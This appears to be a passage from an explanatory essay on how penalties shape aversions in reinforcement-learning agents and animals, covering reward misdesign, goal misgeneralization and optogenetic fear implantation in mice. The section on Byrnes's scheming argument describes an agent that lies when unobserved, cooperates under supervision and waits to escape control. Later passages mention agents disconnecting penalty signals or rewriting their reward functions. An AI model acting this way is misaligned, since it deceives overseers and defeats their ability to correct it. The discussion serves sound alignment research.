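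The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is probably also safe in a similar one, with the risk growing at most in proportion to the difference. Even so, they prove that in general an agent must keep asking at a constant rate or, in the worst case, it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never makes a fatal mistake. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary, risk-free setting, the agent can ask less and less often, and the gap between its chance of survival and the mentor's shrinks to zero as the time horizon grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this work with the same goal for the agent.

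The agent in this model never observes a payoff, including penalties, yet it can learn to avoid catastrophes without suffering one. In exchange, it gives up the aim of performing as well as possible, which forces other agents to try everything, and aims only to be about as safe as its mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, the guarantee allows the agent roughly the same chance.

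## How a written penalty can produce the wrong aversion

An agent can learn quickly from its penalties, remember them permanently and still end up averse to the wrong thing. The designer may have made the penalty too small or too large relative to the agent's other rewards, or attached a sensible penalty to the wrong event. Even when she has made neither mistake, the agent can learn something she didn't intend if her rewards are consistent with more than one way of behaving.

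### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a self-driving car earns 1 for every kilometre and loses 100 for a crash, while a parked car earns 0. The car will keep driving despite crashes whenever driving earns more than the penalty takes away. If it crashes once every k kilometres, it earns an average of 1 − 100/k per kilometre, which is positive whenever k is above 100. A car that crashes every 150 kilometres therefore does better than one that never leaves the garage. To keep the car parked until it can go 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the designer has to raise the penalty to 100,000.

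*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) looked for this kind of error in published work on reinforcement learning for driving. It reviewed 19 papers and studied 10 of them closely. Nine of those 10 gave enough information to compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never moves. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give a simple example in which a car earns 1 for each of four stretches of road and then loses 1 for crashing. It finishes with 3, while a parked car gets 0.

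A reward function can pass this test and still accept far too much risk. To measure the risk, Knox and colleagues calculate the probability of arriving, p, at which a trip is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

value of parking = p × value of arriving + (1 − p) × value of crashing

In one example from the slides, arriving is worth 10, parking 0 and crashing −50. Driving and parking have the same expected value when the probability of arriving is 5/6, so a car that crashed on almost one trip in six would still do better on average by driving. For the two to be equal at one crash in 10,000 trips, crashing would have to be worth −99,990.

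Knox and colleagues converted these balance points into kilometres per crash. Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still count as acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply, but the result holds for the other eight.

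An enormous penalty can instead keep a car from ever learning to drive. A beginner crashes constantly, so a car that loses 100,000 each time may correctly learn to stay parked. The ordinary learner in the apple-collecting arena had similar trouble with larger penalties. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a car that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full size as the car improves. Another problem, described in the slides, is clipping, which limits every reward to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, a penalty of a million for a collision shrinks to 1, the same size as a reward of 1 for arriving.

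The penalty that prevents the most accidents is not always the best one. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to walk. The robot may do better overall if it sometimes falls and starts again than if it puts avoiding falls above everything else. The designer sets the penalty for a restart, which determines how strongly the robot avoids falling.

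### Adding the same number to every reward

A penalty can be far larger than any reward in the task and still fail to deter the agent. Suppose a robot stands next to a pool of lava, 15 steps from its goal. It gains 2 points for reaching the goal, loses 1 for every step, and loses 10 for touching the lava, which also ends the run. Walking to the goal totals 2 − 15 = −13, while jumping into the lava at once totals −1 − 10 = −11. The robot gets its best score by jumping, because ending the run avoids the penalties for further steps.

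Multiplying every reward by 10 changes nothing, since the totals become −130 and −110. Raising the lava penalty above 12 would solve the problem. Adding a constant to every reward can also solve it, or create a new one:

| Added to every reward | Walking to the goal | Jumping into the lava | Wandering for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13 | −11 | −100 |
| 1 | 2 | −10 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | −9 | 100 |

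If 1 is added to the reward for each step, the robot walks to the goal but has no reason to hurry. If 2 is added, each step earns a positive reward, so the robot does best to avoid both the lava and the goal and wander for as long as it can.

The constant has this effect because the robot receives it at every step, and the three courses of action have different lengths. Knox says that for a constant to be harmless, every possible course from any given state must last equally long. Endless tasks meet this condition, which is why adding 20 to every reward made no difference in the earlier example. Tasks with a fixed number of steps also meet it. If the lava run always lasted 15 steps, and the robot kept losing 1 per step after it fell in, jumping would total −25. Adding any constant would then raise both totals by 15 times that constant, and reaching the goal would still score 12 more than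 jumping.

Even where adding a constant to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, it can make that behaviour harder to learn. *Reward Centering* (2024) reports that standard methods for endless tasks perform much worse after such a shift. A likely reason is that the agent has to learn a large amount common to all its value estimates along with the small differences between actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, adding 20 to each reward adds 2,000 to every estimate. Methods that first subtract the average reward are unaffected.

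### Tuning by trial and error

Designers usually try to find and fix mistakes in a penalty by training an agent, watching what it does and changing the numbers. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. All eight autonomous-driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had also used trial and error.

Trial and error would reveal that a robot jumps into lava, but it also fits the reward values to the particular learner the designer is using. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions in their grid world, where the agent has to eat and drink, and ranked them by how much time the agents spent fed. The ranking with one discount factor bore little relation to the ranking with another. One reward function gave agents 0.1 when they were fed and not thirsty, and a penalty of 1 otherwise. With a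 discount factor of 0.8, agents were fed for about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps. With a factor of 0.99, they were fed for only about 13,000.

The 30 experts in the study also fitted their rewards to their learning algorithms. Twenty-two of them tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had discarded a version that did far better with one or more of three standard algorithms. Most of the reward functions that failed to encode the task did so only when the food and water were far apart on the grid. With the two in adjacent corners, 83% of the experts' reward functions worked.

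Most of the experts (83%) rated each condition in isolation. One gave a reward of 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. Each number looks reasonable, but the best policy is again to stay at the water, because drinking earns a safe 0.3, while leaving for the food risks a walk back hungry and thirsty at −1 per step. The designer wanted the agent to dislike hunger and thirst together, but an agent trained on these rewards would learn to stay away from the food.

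Most of these experts were students, and each had only an hour, so professional teams may make fewer mistakes, though the driving papers suggest that they still make some. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared writing rewards with stating a goal, and found that people without AI expertise handled rewards just as well as goals, although they strongly preferred goals.

### Penalties on the wrong event

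Many reward functions penalise behaviour that tends to accompany a bad outcome, rather than the outcome itself. In 13 of the 19 driving papers, the reward function included hints about how to drive, such as a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving erratically. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy explain in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. If the belief is wrong in some situation, the agent avoids something harmless or useful. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that driving researchers paid too little attention to reward design.

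A designer who avoids such hints can still penalise only what she detects. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. With such a function, a penalty for lying is the same training signal as a penalty for getting caught lying. Byrnes argues that a capable agent will therefore become averse to getting caught, and will cooperate under supervision while looking for a chance to escape control.

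Suppose that an honest report earns 1, a lie that passes earns 2, and a lie that the supervisor catches earns −10. If she catches half of all lies, lying earns −4 on average, and an agent that can't tell which lies she will catch does best to be honest. An agent that can tell learns two values, −10 for the lies she would catch and 2 for the others, and it keeps telling the others. Raising the penalty to 1,000 makes no difference to this agent, because it avoids the lies that are penalized.

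Byrnes considers the objection that designers could set traps, in which the agent wrongly thinks nobody is watching, and penalise it until it loses the desire to misbehave. Byrnes answers with the example of a prisoner whom the guards have caught and harshly punished after several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the front door open, the prisoner will not sit and wait for the police, because he still wants to leave and the punishments only taught him which attempts fail.

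The agent might instead learn "don't lie" because that rule is simpler than "don't lie if someone might notice", though existing programs already learn such exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. A third proposal is to have a classifier trained on many examples of good and bad behaviour assign the penalties. Byrnes expects that an agent able to fool a person could also fool a classifier trained on people's labels.

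Some of the other objections limit the argument's scope. Designers could keep an agent too ignorant to scheme, or reward it for short-term steps that a person approves of instead of long-term results. Byrnes doubts that either kind of agent would be capable enough. Chatbots trained on human ratings don't scheme this way, he argues, partly because most of their abilities come from predicting text. He expects commercial pressure to remove only the lies that people notice.

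The remaining objection comes from the researcher Paul Christiano, who hopes that the reward function can get smarter along with the agent. Byrnes takes this to mean something like AI assistants that help catch misbehaviour, and replies that these assistants won't be perfect. A commenter Byrnes calls Rohin answered that they don't have to be, as long as the agent can't systematically exploit their mistakes. Rohin also accused Byrnes of assuming that the scheming AI would be flawless while the helpful ones had weaknesses.

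The numbers above support Rohin up to a point. Suppose the supervisor catches a fraction q of the lies that the agent takes to be safe. Such a lie earns 2(1 − q) − 10q = 2 − 12q on average. When q exceeds 1/12, this is less than the 1 that honesty earns. The supervisor can miss most of these lies and still leave the agent better off being honest, and a larger penalty now does help. Byrnes granted that good assistants might stop an agent from sliding far into deception and rewrote the passage, but he kept the claim that the agent would still want to misbehave if it were sure of getting away with it. That claim is consistent with Rohin's point, since an agent that stays honest only because q is above 1/12 is averse to getting caught rather than to lying.

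Rohin also argued that training rewards actions over a limited period, so a long-term grab for power should appeal to the agent only if it pays off within that period. Byrnes replied that people make plans that go beyond anything in their past rewards, and mentioned his ten-year-old son's 30-year career plan. Rohin thought Byrnes had shown at most that scheming might happen, and this seems the better conclusion. The essay relies on reasoning and analogies, and whether an agent schemes depends on how often it gets away with small violations and how well it can predict when it will get away with them.

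Byrnes thinks the solution may be a reward function that responds to what the agent is thinking. *Reward Function Design* (2025) illustrates this with a fear of spiders. Genes can build in a penalty for seeing a big spider, but they can't directly detect one that is nearby and out of sight. If only seeing a spider carried a penalty, people would feel better as soon as they closed their eyes, and would eventually learn that hidden spiders are fine. Byrnes suggests the brain also generates a penalty when a person believes a spider is near. A commenter on the scheming essay objected that an agent could learn to fake whatever internal signal the designer relied on. Byrnes partly agreed, and said he still had to work out how far his argument applies to such reward functions.

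### Learning something else from a correct signal

Even a penalty of the right size on the right event doesn't determine what the agent learns from it. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner describes someone who enjoys a slice of pizza with friends. The reward reinforces the decisions that led to it, such as meeting those friends, walking to that shop or taking out a wallet, so they become more likely in similar situations. By the same reasoning, a robot penalized for burning its gripper might become less likely to touch hotplates, reach for shiny objects or enter the kitchen at all.

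An agent whose goal was reward itself would choose the reward without the completed task over the completed task without the reward. If it were trained with penalties, it would be as satisfied to disconnect the penalty signal and leave its gripper on the hotplate as to move the gripper away. Turner doubts that agents will usually form this goal, because a robot learning to pick up trash has no more cause to think about reward than about the colour of the walls. Selecting agents for high reward doesn't show that they will seek it either, since evolution selected humans for reproductive success and most people don't make that their aim. The theorems that guarantee the highest-reward policy apply only to learners that try everything, which for a person would include cocaine.

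A 2023 note limits Turner's essay to model-free methods that adjust the policy directly. The writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* takes up this dispute. The planner in the corridor example partly supports Gwern, since it chooses whatever its model predicts will earn the most reward. Turner's essay also allows that training on many different tasks might favour thoughts about reward, because the tasks have reward in common. *Physics of RL* finds this effect in a mathematical toy model, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports early signs of motivations that resemble reward-seeking in real systems. In a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner says that most observed cheating is specification gaming, in which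 a model finds an unintended way to score well without caring about the score. A commenter doubted that this distinction is natural.

Whether or not an agent cares about reward, it can learn a goal that matched the reward only in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that earned a reward only for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin during training. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels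 made the mistake much less common.

Later that year, Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind described an agent that earned points for collecting apples and lost points when a monster attacked it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one attacking monster. The training games were short and usually had monsters until the end, so collecting shields made sense. In longer games, the agent kept collecting shields after the last monster was gone, when it should have switched to apples. It had learned to seek shields, although the penalty was for being attacked.

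Byrnes thinks people provide the clearest examples. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though their brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. Some alcoholics bring their rewards into line with their values by adding a penalty: they take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. Both groups are averse to something their innate reward system would reinforce. This is sensible from their point of view, but a designer would have trouble predicting an agent that edited its rewards in the same way. The agent also judges a plan by its value estimates before it acts, and any correcting penalty comes afterwards, which is too late if the plan is to escape or to rewrite the reward function.

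### Whether prohibitions last

Turner also argues that penalties make a poor basis for an agent's values even if they work as intended. *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions* compares a liking for juice with a rule against killing. A baby first learns to drink juice in front of her, then to turn toward juice nearby, then to walk to it from farther away, and eventually to plan for it. Each success strengthens the steps that led to it, so the liking spreads to new situations.

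When a rule against killing works, the agent stops and has no next step to learn, so Turner expects the rule to stay primitive while the agent's other goals become more sophisticated. Because the rule gets in the way of those goals, the agent may find plans that lead to deaths, but not obviously enough to trigger the rule. Turner would therefore train an agent to protect people. He presents the argument as a guess based on intuition and offers no experiment.

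One commenter replied that the difference depends on how much the agent's choices affect the outcome. Most agents can easily avoid killing anyone, so almost every choice leads to the same result and training has nothing to reinforce. But the same is true of juice for a child who always carries a juice dispenser or who is in a desert with no juice. This explanation fits the forgetting described earlier, where networks lost their aversions once they no longer had disasters to learn from. It also suggests that a prohibition could develop further where killing someone by accident is easy, although another commenter, who defended Turner's view, still felt that some difference would remain.

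A further objection is that rewards and penalties should not differ deeply, because zero is an arbitrary point on the scale. But the effect of a penalty depends on how the penalized options compare with staying out, as it did for the car that could stay parked. Suppose a robot can stay outside a room and earn 0, or enter and press one of two buttons, which earn 2 and 1, and that all three options take equally long. It does best to enter. If the designer subtracts 3 from both buttons, they earn −1 and −2, and the robot should stay outside, although the gap between the buttons is the same. If she also subtracts 3 from staying outside, the robot should enter again.

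A reply in the same discussion points out that this reasoning is about the best possible policy. While an agent is still learning, positive rewards strengthen the routines that led to them and negative rewards weaken them, so two agents could generalise differently even if the best policy were the same for both. However, many algorithms measure each reward against what the agent expected. Avoiding an expected penalty then counts as a success, as Turner acknowledges, but only until the agent expects to avoid it. Getting juice likewise stops counting as a success once the agent expects it.

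A designer can also choose a formula that treats scores below zero differently from scores above it. In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2023) score each of an agent's objectives separately and transform the scores before adding them. A positive score x becomes ln(x + 1), which grows slowly, and a negative one becomes 1 − e^(−x), which falls steeply. Suppose a plan scores 10 on one objective and −3 on another, while doing nothing scores 0 on both. A plain sum favours the plan by 7 to 0. With the transformation, the plan gets 2.4 − 19.1 = −16.7, so the agent does nothing.

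On three of four tasks in simple grid worlds, this agent learned faster than one with fixed safety thresholds. But its caution depends on where zero lies. If the designer adds 5 to all four scores, the plan gets 3.9 and doing nothing gets 3.6, so the agent goes ahead. The designer therefore has to decide what counts as a loss for each objective.

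## Innate and implanted aversions in animals

The robots described so far began with estimates of zero, so each of their aversions had to come from a penalty, a model or a designer's edit. Animals, however, have some aversions from birth. A laboratory mouse will freeze the first time it smells a compound found in fox droppings, even if its family has lived in cages for generations. Neuroscientists have also produced new aversions in mice by stimulating particular brain cells, which at first seems equivalent to a designer editing a robot's estimates.

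### Fear at first smell

*The smell of fear* (Rosen, Asok and Chakraborty, 2015) reviews research on the compound trimethylthiazoline, or TMT. Laboratory-bred rats and mice freeze when they first smell TMT, about as much as they freeze at a cue that has come to signal an electric shock. More TMT produces more freezing, and the response doesn't fade with repeated exposure. The freezing distinguishes TMT from merely unpleasant smells such as acrid butyric acid, which rodents avoid without freezing to any significant degree.

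The response to TMT varies between strains. Sprague–Dawley and Long–Evans rats freeze at it but Wistar rats do not, and laboratories have reported conflicting results for one strain of mouse. Rosen and colleagues suggest that some strains may not smell it as well. According to *Avoidance and contextual learning induced by a kairomone*, several researchers doubt that TMT acts as a predator signal, partly because animals that smell it in a plain box don't learn to fear the box, whereas animals that smell a cat do. They do learn to avoid the TMT side of a two-compartment box. Mice don't have to learn to react to TMT, whether or not they take it for a fox.

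Mice have about 1,000 kinds of smell receptor. Nerve cells with the same kind of receptor send their fibres to the same few spots, called glomeruli, in the olfactory bulb, the brain's first relay station for smell. TMT activates more than 20 glomeruli. *Neural Circuitry for Stress Information of Environmental and Internal Odor Worlds* (Mori and Sakano, 2022) describes a 2007 study by a team in Japan of mutant mice in which a toxin had killed the cells that supply the top, or dorsal, part of the bulb. The mice showed no fear of TMT, although they could still detect it and could tell apart two chemically similar odours. They learned to fear TMT when the researchers paired it with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes sickness.

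A smell can therefore frighten an animal in two ways, which depend on different cells. In Mori and Sakano's account, one set of neurons carries signals from the olfactory bulb directly to the amygdala, which helps produce emotional responses. Another set carries the overall pattern of the smell to areas that match it with memories. The mutant mice had lost the part of the bulb that starts the inborn fear, but they could still learn to associate smells detected by the rest of the bulb with a bad experience.

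The inborn fear also has separable parts. *Immobility responses are induced by photoactivation of single glomerular species* reports that mice froze but did not move away when light activated a single type of TMT-sensitive receptor cell. Mice without that receptor still froze at real TMT, but less, probably because other glomeruli made up for the loss. If an aversion is a disposition to steer away from something, freezing alone would hardly count.

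Early experience can weaken an inborn aversion. Mori and Sakano describe newborn mice that were exposed during their first week to the smell of a compound related to TMT that mice normally find aversive. The mice later became more sensitive to the smell, but it calmed them and lowered their levels of a stress hormone. In mice that could not make the hormone oxytocin, early exposure still increased sensitivity, but the smell did not calm them.

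An aversion that mice don't have to learn may still reflect what happened to earlier mice, since foxes presumably ate more of those that failed to react. Learning can also help make a trait innate. In *Sinking In*, Heyes, Chater and Dwyer (2020) discuss the Baldwin effect, in which a response that animals at first had to learn acquires a genetic basis over generations.

### Implanting a fear with light

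Optogenetics is a technique for switching on chosen neurons. Researchers give the neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein and then shine light on them through an optical fibre. Vetere, Tran and colleagues used optogenetics in *Memory formation in the absence of experience* (2019) to teach mice to avoid a smell they had never encountered, without giving them a shock.

The researchers first trained mice in the ordinary way, by pairing the smell of acetophenone with a foot shock. They then let the mice move around a rectangular box with acetophenone at one end and carvone at the other. Scientific American's *A Successful Artificial Memory Has Been Created* compares the two smells to cherry blossom and caraway. Acetophenone activates a glomerulus called M72, among others, but carvone does not activate M72.

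Next the researchers replaced the smell with light. In each of ten trials, light pulses stimulated a mouse's M72 for ten seconds, at four pulses a second, and the mouse received a 0.7-milliamp shock in the last second. These mice later avoided real acetophenone.

In the fully artificial version, they also replaced the shock, by stimulating fibres that run from the lateral habenula, a small structure active during punishment, to the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region rich in dopamine neurons. The M72 pulses continued throughout training, while the habenula fibres received half-second bursts of faster pulses, with two seconds between bursts. Again, the mice avoided acetophenone the first time they encountered it.

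Several controls rule out simpler explanations. Twelve mice received the two kinds of stimulation paired, and eight received them unpaired. Only the paired mice learned the aversion. To check that light in the midbrain was not itself unpleasant, the researchers paired it with real acetophenone in another 12 mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein. These mice did not come to avoid the smell. In ten more mice, they stimulated M72 together with a different input to the midbrain, one that carries reward, and the mice came to prefer acetophenone. Baxter and Upright (2019), in *Memories light the corners of my mind*, emphasise that the pattern of stimulation determined whether mice sought or avoided the odour.

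In one comparison group of 12 mice trained with real acetophenone and real shocks, the average preference score was about 0.84 standard deviations below zero, where zero means no preference. If the scores roughly followed a normal distribution, about one mouse in five would have shown no avoidance even after the shocks. In the comparison group without the light-sensitive protein, the average was 0.14 standard deviations from zero.

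Vetere and colleagues also compared brain activity during recall, using a protein that builds up in recently active cells. Across 18 brain regions, activity in mice with the implanted memory correlated strongly with activity in mice with the real one (r = 0.77). But the correlation was just as strong (r = 0.80) between mice that had received only the smell and mice that had received only the M72 light, without punishment. Most of the match could therefore be unrelated to the memory. Stronger evidence that the two memories are alike is that mice needed the basolateral amygdala to recall either one.

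Later experiments support parts of the result. In *Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food*, researchers paired light on another acetophenone-sensitive glomerulus with sugar-coated food, and the mice later preferred real acetophenone. Mice without the light-sensitive protein showed no preference. *Entirely synthetic memory inception via dual optogenetic activation* reports using light to replace both the smell and the punishment or reward in vinegar flies. Making the two signals coincide was enough for the flies to form memories, even though the light came in plain on-off pulses that did not copy the timing of natural signals.

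### Skipping experience or counterfeiting it

Vetere and colleagues supplied two false signals, and the mouse's own learning connected them to form an aversion. When the signals did not occur together, the mouse learned no aversion. The Scientist's *Messing with a Mouse's Memory* calls the result a "completely false memory", which suggests, not quite accurately, that the researchers placed a finished memory in the brain.

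The equivalent for the robot in the corridor would be to send its camera false images of the corridor and its learning rule a false reward of −10, then let the rule update the value table. A designer who writes −9 into the table directly doesn't need the robot to learn anything. To do the same to a mouse, an experimenter would have to alter the connections between the cells that respond to the smell and the cells that produce avoidance, without sending any signals for the mouse to learn from.

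Vetere's mice did skip contact with the real smell and the real shock. It is harder to know whether they also skipped an unpleasant experience. Stimulating M72 may have smelled of something, and stimulating the habenula pathway may have felt bad. If so, each mouse had a bad experience of a harm that never occurred. The experiment therefore shows that an animal can acquire an aversion without the relevant event, but it doesn't show that the animal can do so without anything that functions as experience. (Whether such an aversion is any less the mouse's own is a separate philosophical question.)

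### Fleeing without learning

An aversive signal doesn't always leave a lasting aversion. Swanson, Ortiz-Guzman and colleagues (2022), in *Activation of basal forebrain-to-lateral habenula circuitry drives reflexive aversion*, used light to stimulate fibres that run to the habenula from the basal forebrain, a region that responds to smells, among other things. They put seven mice in an unmarked arena and turned on the light whenever a mouse entered one half. The mice spent 28% of their time in that half, compared with 51% for control mice without the light-sensitive protein. Their visits lasted about 8 seconds on average, compared with 17.5 for the controls, but they returned at least as often as the controls did.

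The researchers then marked the stimulated half with striped walls and trained the mice for 20 minutes a day over three days. On the fourth day they left the light off. The mice spent 51% of their time on the striped side, as would be expected of untrained mice. The same mice could learn from a foot shock. Both 2 and 24 hours after receiving one, they froze in the place where it had happened.

By the earlier definition, these mice had no aversion to the striped side, because they were no longer disposed to avoid it once the light was off. They were like a robot that jumps back every time it touches the fire but has a learning rate of 0. Their stress hormones also did not rise above those of the controls. Swanson and colleagues call the response "reflex-like".

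The urge to leave competed with hunger, however, so it acted like an aversion rather than a constraint or an overriding reflex. When the researchers put food in the stimulated zone, hungry mice stayed about 2 seconds per visit, compared with 16 for the controls, but they ate faster and did not eat significantly less overall. They also made more of their trips to the high-fat food than to the ordinary food.

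The mice may have learned something from the stimulation, however, and then forgotten it because the stimulation also disrupted their memory. To test this, Swanson and colleagues let mice explore two identical objects for 10 minutes, then stimulated the circuit for another 10. Mice normally spend more time on a new object than on a familiar one. A day later, the control mice scored 34 on an index of this preference, where 0 means no preference, but the stimulated mice scored close to 0. When the same mice did the task without stimulation, they scored 29. The stimulation had disrupted a memory unrelated to the aversion. The experiment shows that an animal can flee something without learning to avoid it, but the mice might have learned a lasting aversion if stimulating the circuit had not also blocked memory.

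Stimulating the next step in the pathway, the fibres from the habenula to the midbrain, can produce such an aversion. *Input-specific control of reward and aversion in the ventral tegmental area* (2012) reports that mice still avoided, the next day, the place where they had received this stimulation. Vetere and colleagues used the same pathway for their artificial punishment. An experimenter who wants to implant an aversion therefore has to find a signal the animal learns from, and cannot identify one just by seeing the animal try to escape right away.

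### Lessons that animals learn easily

Inheritance can also affect what an animal learns from a punishment. In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a click whenever they licked it. They made some rats sick with radiation or lithium chloride and gave others electric shocks. Later they tested the flavour separately from the light and click. Rats that had been sick avoided the flavour but not the light and click, and rats that had been shocked did the reverse.

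Each punishment and each cue worked in one of the combinations, so a weak punishment or an unnoticed cue can't explain the result. The rats seem to learn some pairings much faster than others. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 for a taste followed by sickness and 0.01 for a flash followed by sickness. With the corridor robot's update rule and a penalty of −10, one illness lowers the value of the taste from 0 to −5 but the value of the flash only to −0.1. After ten illnesses, the value of the flash is still only about −0.96. For shocks, the two rates would be reversed.

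Psychologists call this prepared learning. It suits an animal whose illnesses usually come from food. Garcia's group found that rats could learn to avoid a taste even when they fell ill more than an hour after tasting it. Because of prepared learning, someone who controls an animal's punishments does not fully control what it learns to avoid. A designer who uses one learning rate for every cue does not have this problem, but her agent gets no help in working out which of the many things it encountered caused the harm.

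Preparedness can also apply to learning from others. Rhesus monkeys raised in laboratories usually show no fear of snakes, but they can learn it by watching a frightened monkey. In experiments published in 1990, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka edited videotapes so that a monkey seemed to react with the same fear to either a toy snake or artificial flowers. Monkeys that saw another monkey react fearfully to the snake and calmly to the flowers became afraid of snakes, while those that saw the reverse became afraid of neither.

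The monkeys in the second group saw both a frightened monkey and a snake, but they did not come to fear snakes. Seeing a frightened monkey therefore did not simply bring out a faint inborn fear of snakes. In a separate task with food rewards, monkeys learned to use the flower footage as a signal about as quickly as the snake footage, so the flowers were not simply harder to recognise. The monkeys learned to fear snakes from another monkey's reaction, but they probably inherited the ease of learning it.

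An innate aversion can be used to produce a learned one, without a shock or an illness. Rosen and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice drank flavoured water while exposed to TMT, an innately aversive smell, and later avoided that flavour. Mice that smelled banana extract instead learned no such aversion.

### What genes can build in

The fear of TMT shows that genes can build in an aversion to a smell, but it is less clear that they can build in an aversion to something more abstract, such as death. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner argues that they can't do so directly. People learn the concept of death, and the neurons that represent it probably lie in different places in different brains. Genes are fixed before birth and can't encode those locations, so they can't specify a circuit that responds to thoughts of death with fear. Turner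 compares this to finding the concept of a tree in a trained neural network, which is hard even for researchers who can inspect the whole network. He concludes that many human values and biases can't be hard-coded.

This problem does not arise for smell because its signals arrive at predictable places. Mori and Sakano explain that the receptor a cell makes helps to guide its fibre to the right part of the olfactory bulb, and other molecules guide the connections from there to the amygdala. The signals for fox odour therefore take roughly the same route in every mouse, whereas nothing comparable fixes where a brain will store its idea of a fox.

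*The heritability of human values* criticises Turner and Quintin Pope's wider theory using evidence from behaviour genetics, which studies how far genes explain differences between individuals. But even strong evidence that genes influence people's values would not refute Turner's argument. A gene could make someone more afraid of death by making every threat feel worse, without creating a circuit that detects the idea of death. Similarly, the breeds of rat that freeze at TMT and those that don't might differ only in how their noses detect it.

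Byrnes's spider example suggests how genes could indirectly tie an aversion to a learned concept. In the example, the brain penalises the belief that a spider is near as well as the sight of one. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes proposes that the brain learns to extend the signal of a crude inborn spider detector before it produces the penalty. He calls this generalization "upstream" of the reward.

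In a simple model of how this could work, the inborn detector outputs 1 when a spider is in view. A second circuit learns to predict that signal from two inputs, the sight of the spider and the learned concept "spider". Both connections start at 0, so the circuit at first predicts 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first spider raises each connection to 0.5, and together they now predict 1. When the person shuts their eyes, the sight disappears but the concept stays active, so the circuit still outputs 0.5. If the penalty is proportional to the circuit's output and is −10 for a visible spider, it is −5 when the person's eyes are shut.

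No gene had to specify where the concept was, because the circuit formed a connection to it through learning, as the concept was active whenever the detector fired. Byrnes expects this to keep the aversion stable, but in the simple version the aversion would fade whenever the person's eyes were shut. The detector then gives 0, so the prediction of 0.5 is an error, and correcting it reduces the strength of the concept's connection from 0.5 to 0.25. After a few more minutes in the dark, the fear of hidden spiders would be almost gone. The brain would need some rule that stops the circuit from learning when the detector has no clear view.

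An article in the magazine Asterisk sets out the larger theory behind the example. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and a mostly fixed "steering" part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and supplies rewards and reflexes. LeCun's hard-wired cost module would play a somewhat similar role in a machine. The steering part has its own simple visual system, which can detect things like movement, faces and threats. Circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors learn to predict the steering part's reactions, and this connects those reactions to learned concepts. He thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these circuits, covering reactions such as crying, laughing and fleeing.

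Ullman, Harari and Dorfman showed in a computer model that crude signals can train better ones. They gave a system a simple cue for when one object sets another in motion, and it used that cue to learn to recognise hands. It could then learn where people were looking, on the assumption that they tend to look at hands. Ducklings do something similar when they follow the first moving object they see after hatching and come to treat it as their parent. An inborn response to movement is enough to attach them to one particular duck, or to another moving object if they see that first.

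The neural evidence for Byrnes's theory is still indirect. Asterisk cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had put many detailed instructions there, but it doesn't show that Thought Assessors exist, and Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

Even if the theory is right, it doesn't refute Turner, whose claim is about what genes can specify directly. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code to describe, and an adult's desires millions or billions, but hesitates over Turner's wording of his conclusion. Much of the disagreement is about whether an aversion counts as hard-coded when genes supply a crude cue and experience supplies the concept.

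The indirect method works only for concepts that come with a suitable cue, and death has a few. Zebrafish react defensively to two chemicals given off by decaying flesh, and Swanson and colleagues used one of them, cadaverine, as an innately aversive smell for mice. A circuit that learned to predict the reaction to that smell might come to respond to the sight of a carcass, and in a person perhaps to the thought of one. But the circuit would respond to whatever had usually accompanied the smell, so an animal that had found carcasses only in ditches could become averse to ditches, much as the CoinRun agent ended up running to the right.

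## Building or editing an aversion into a machine

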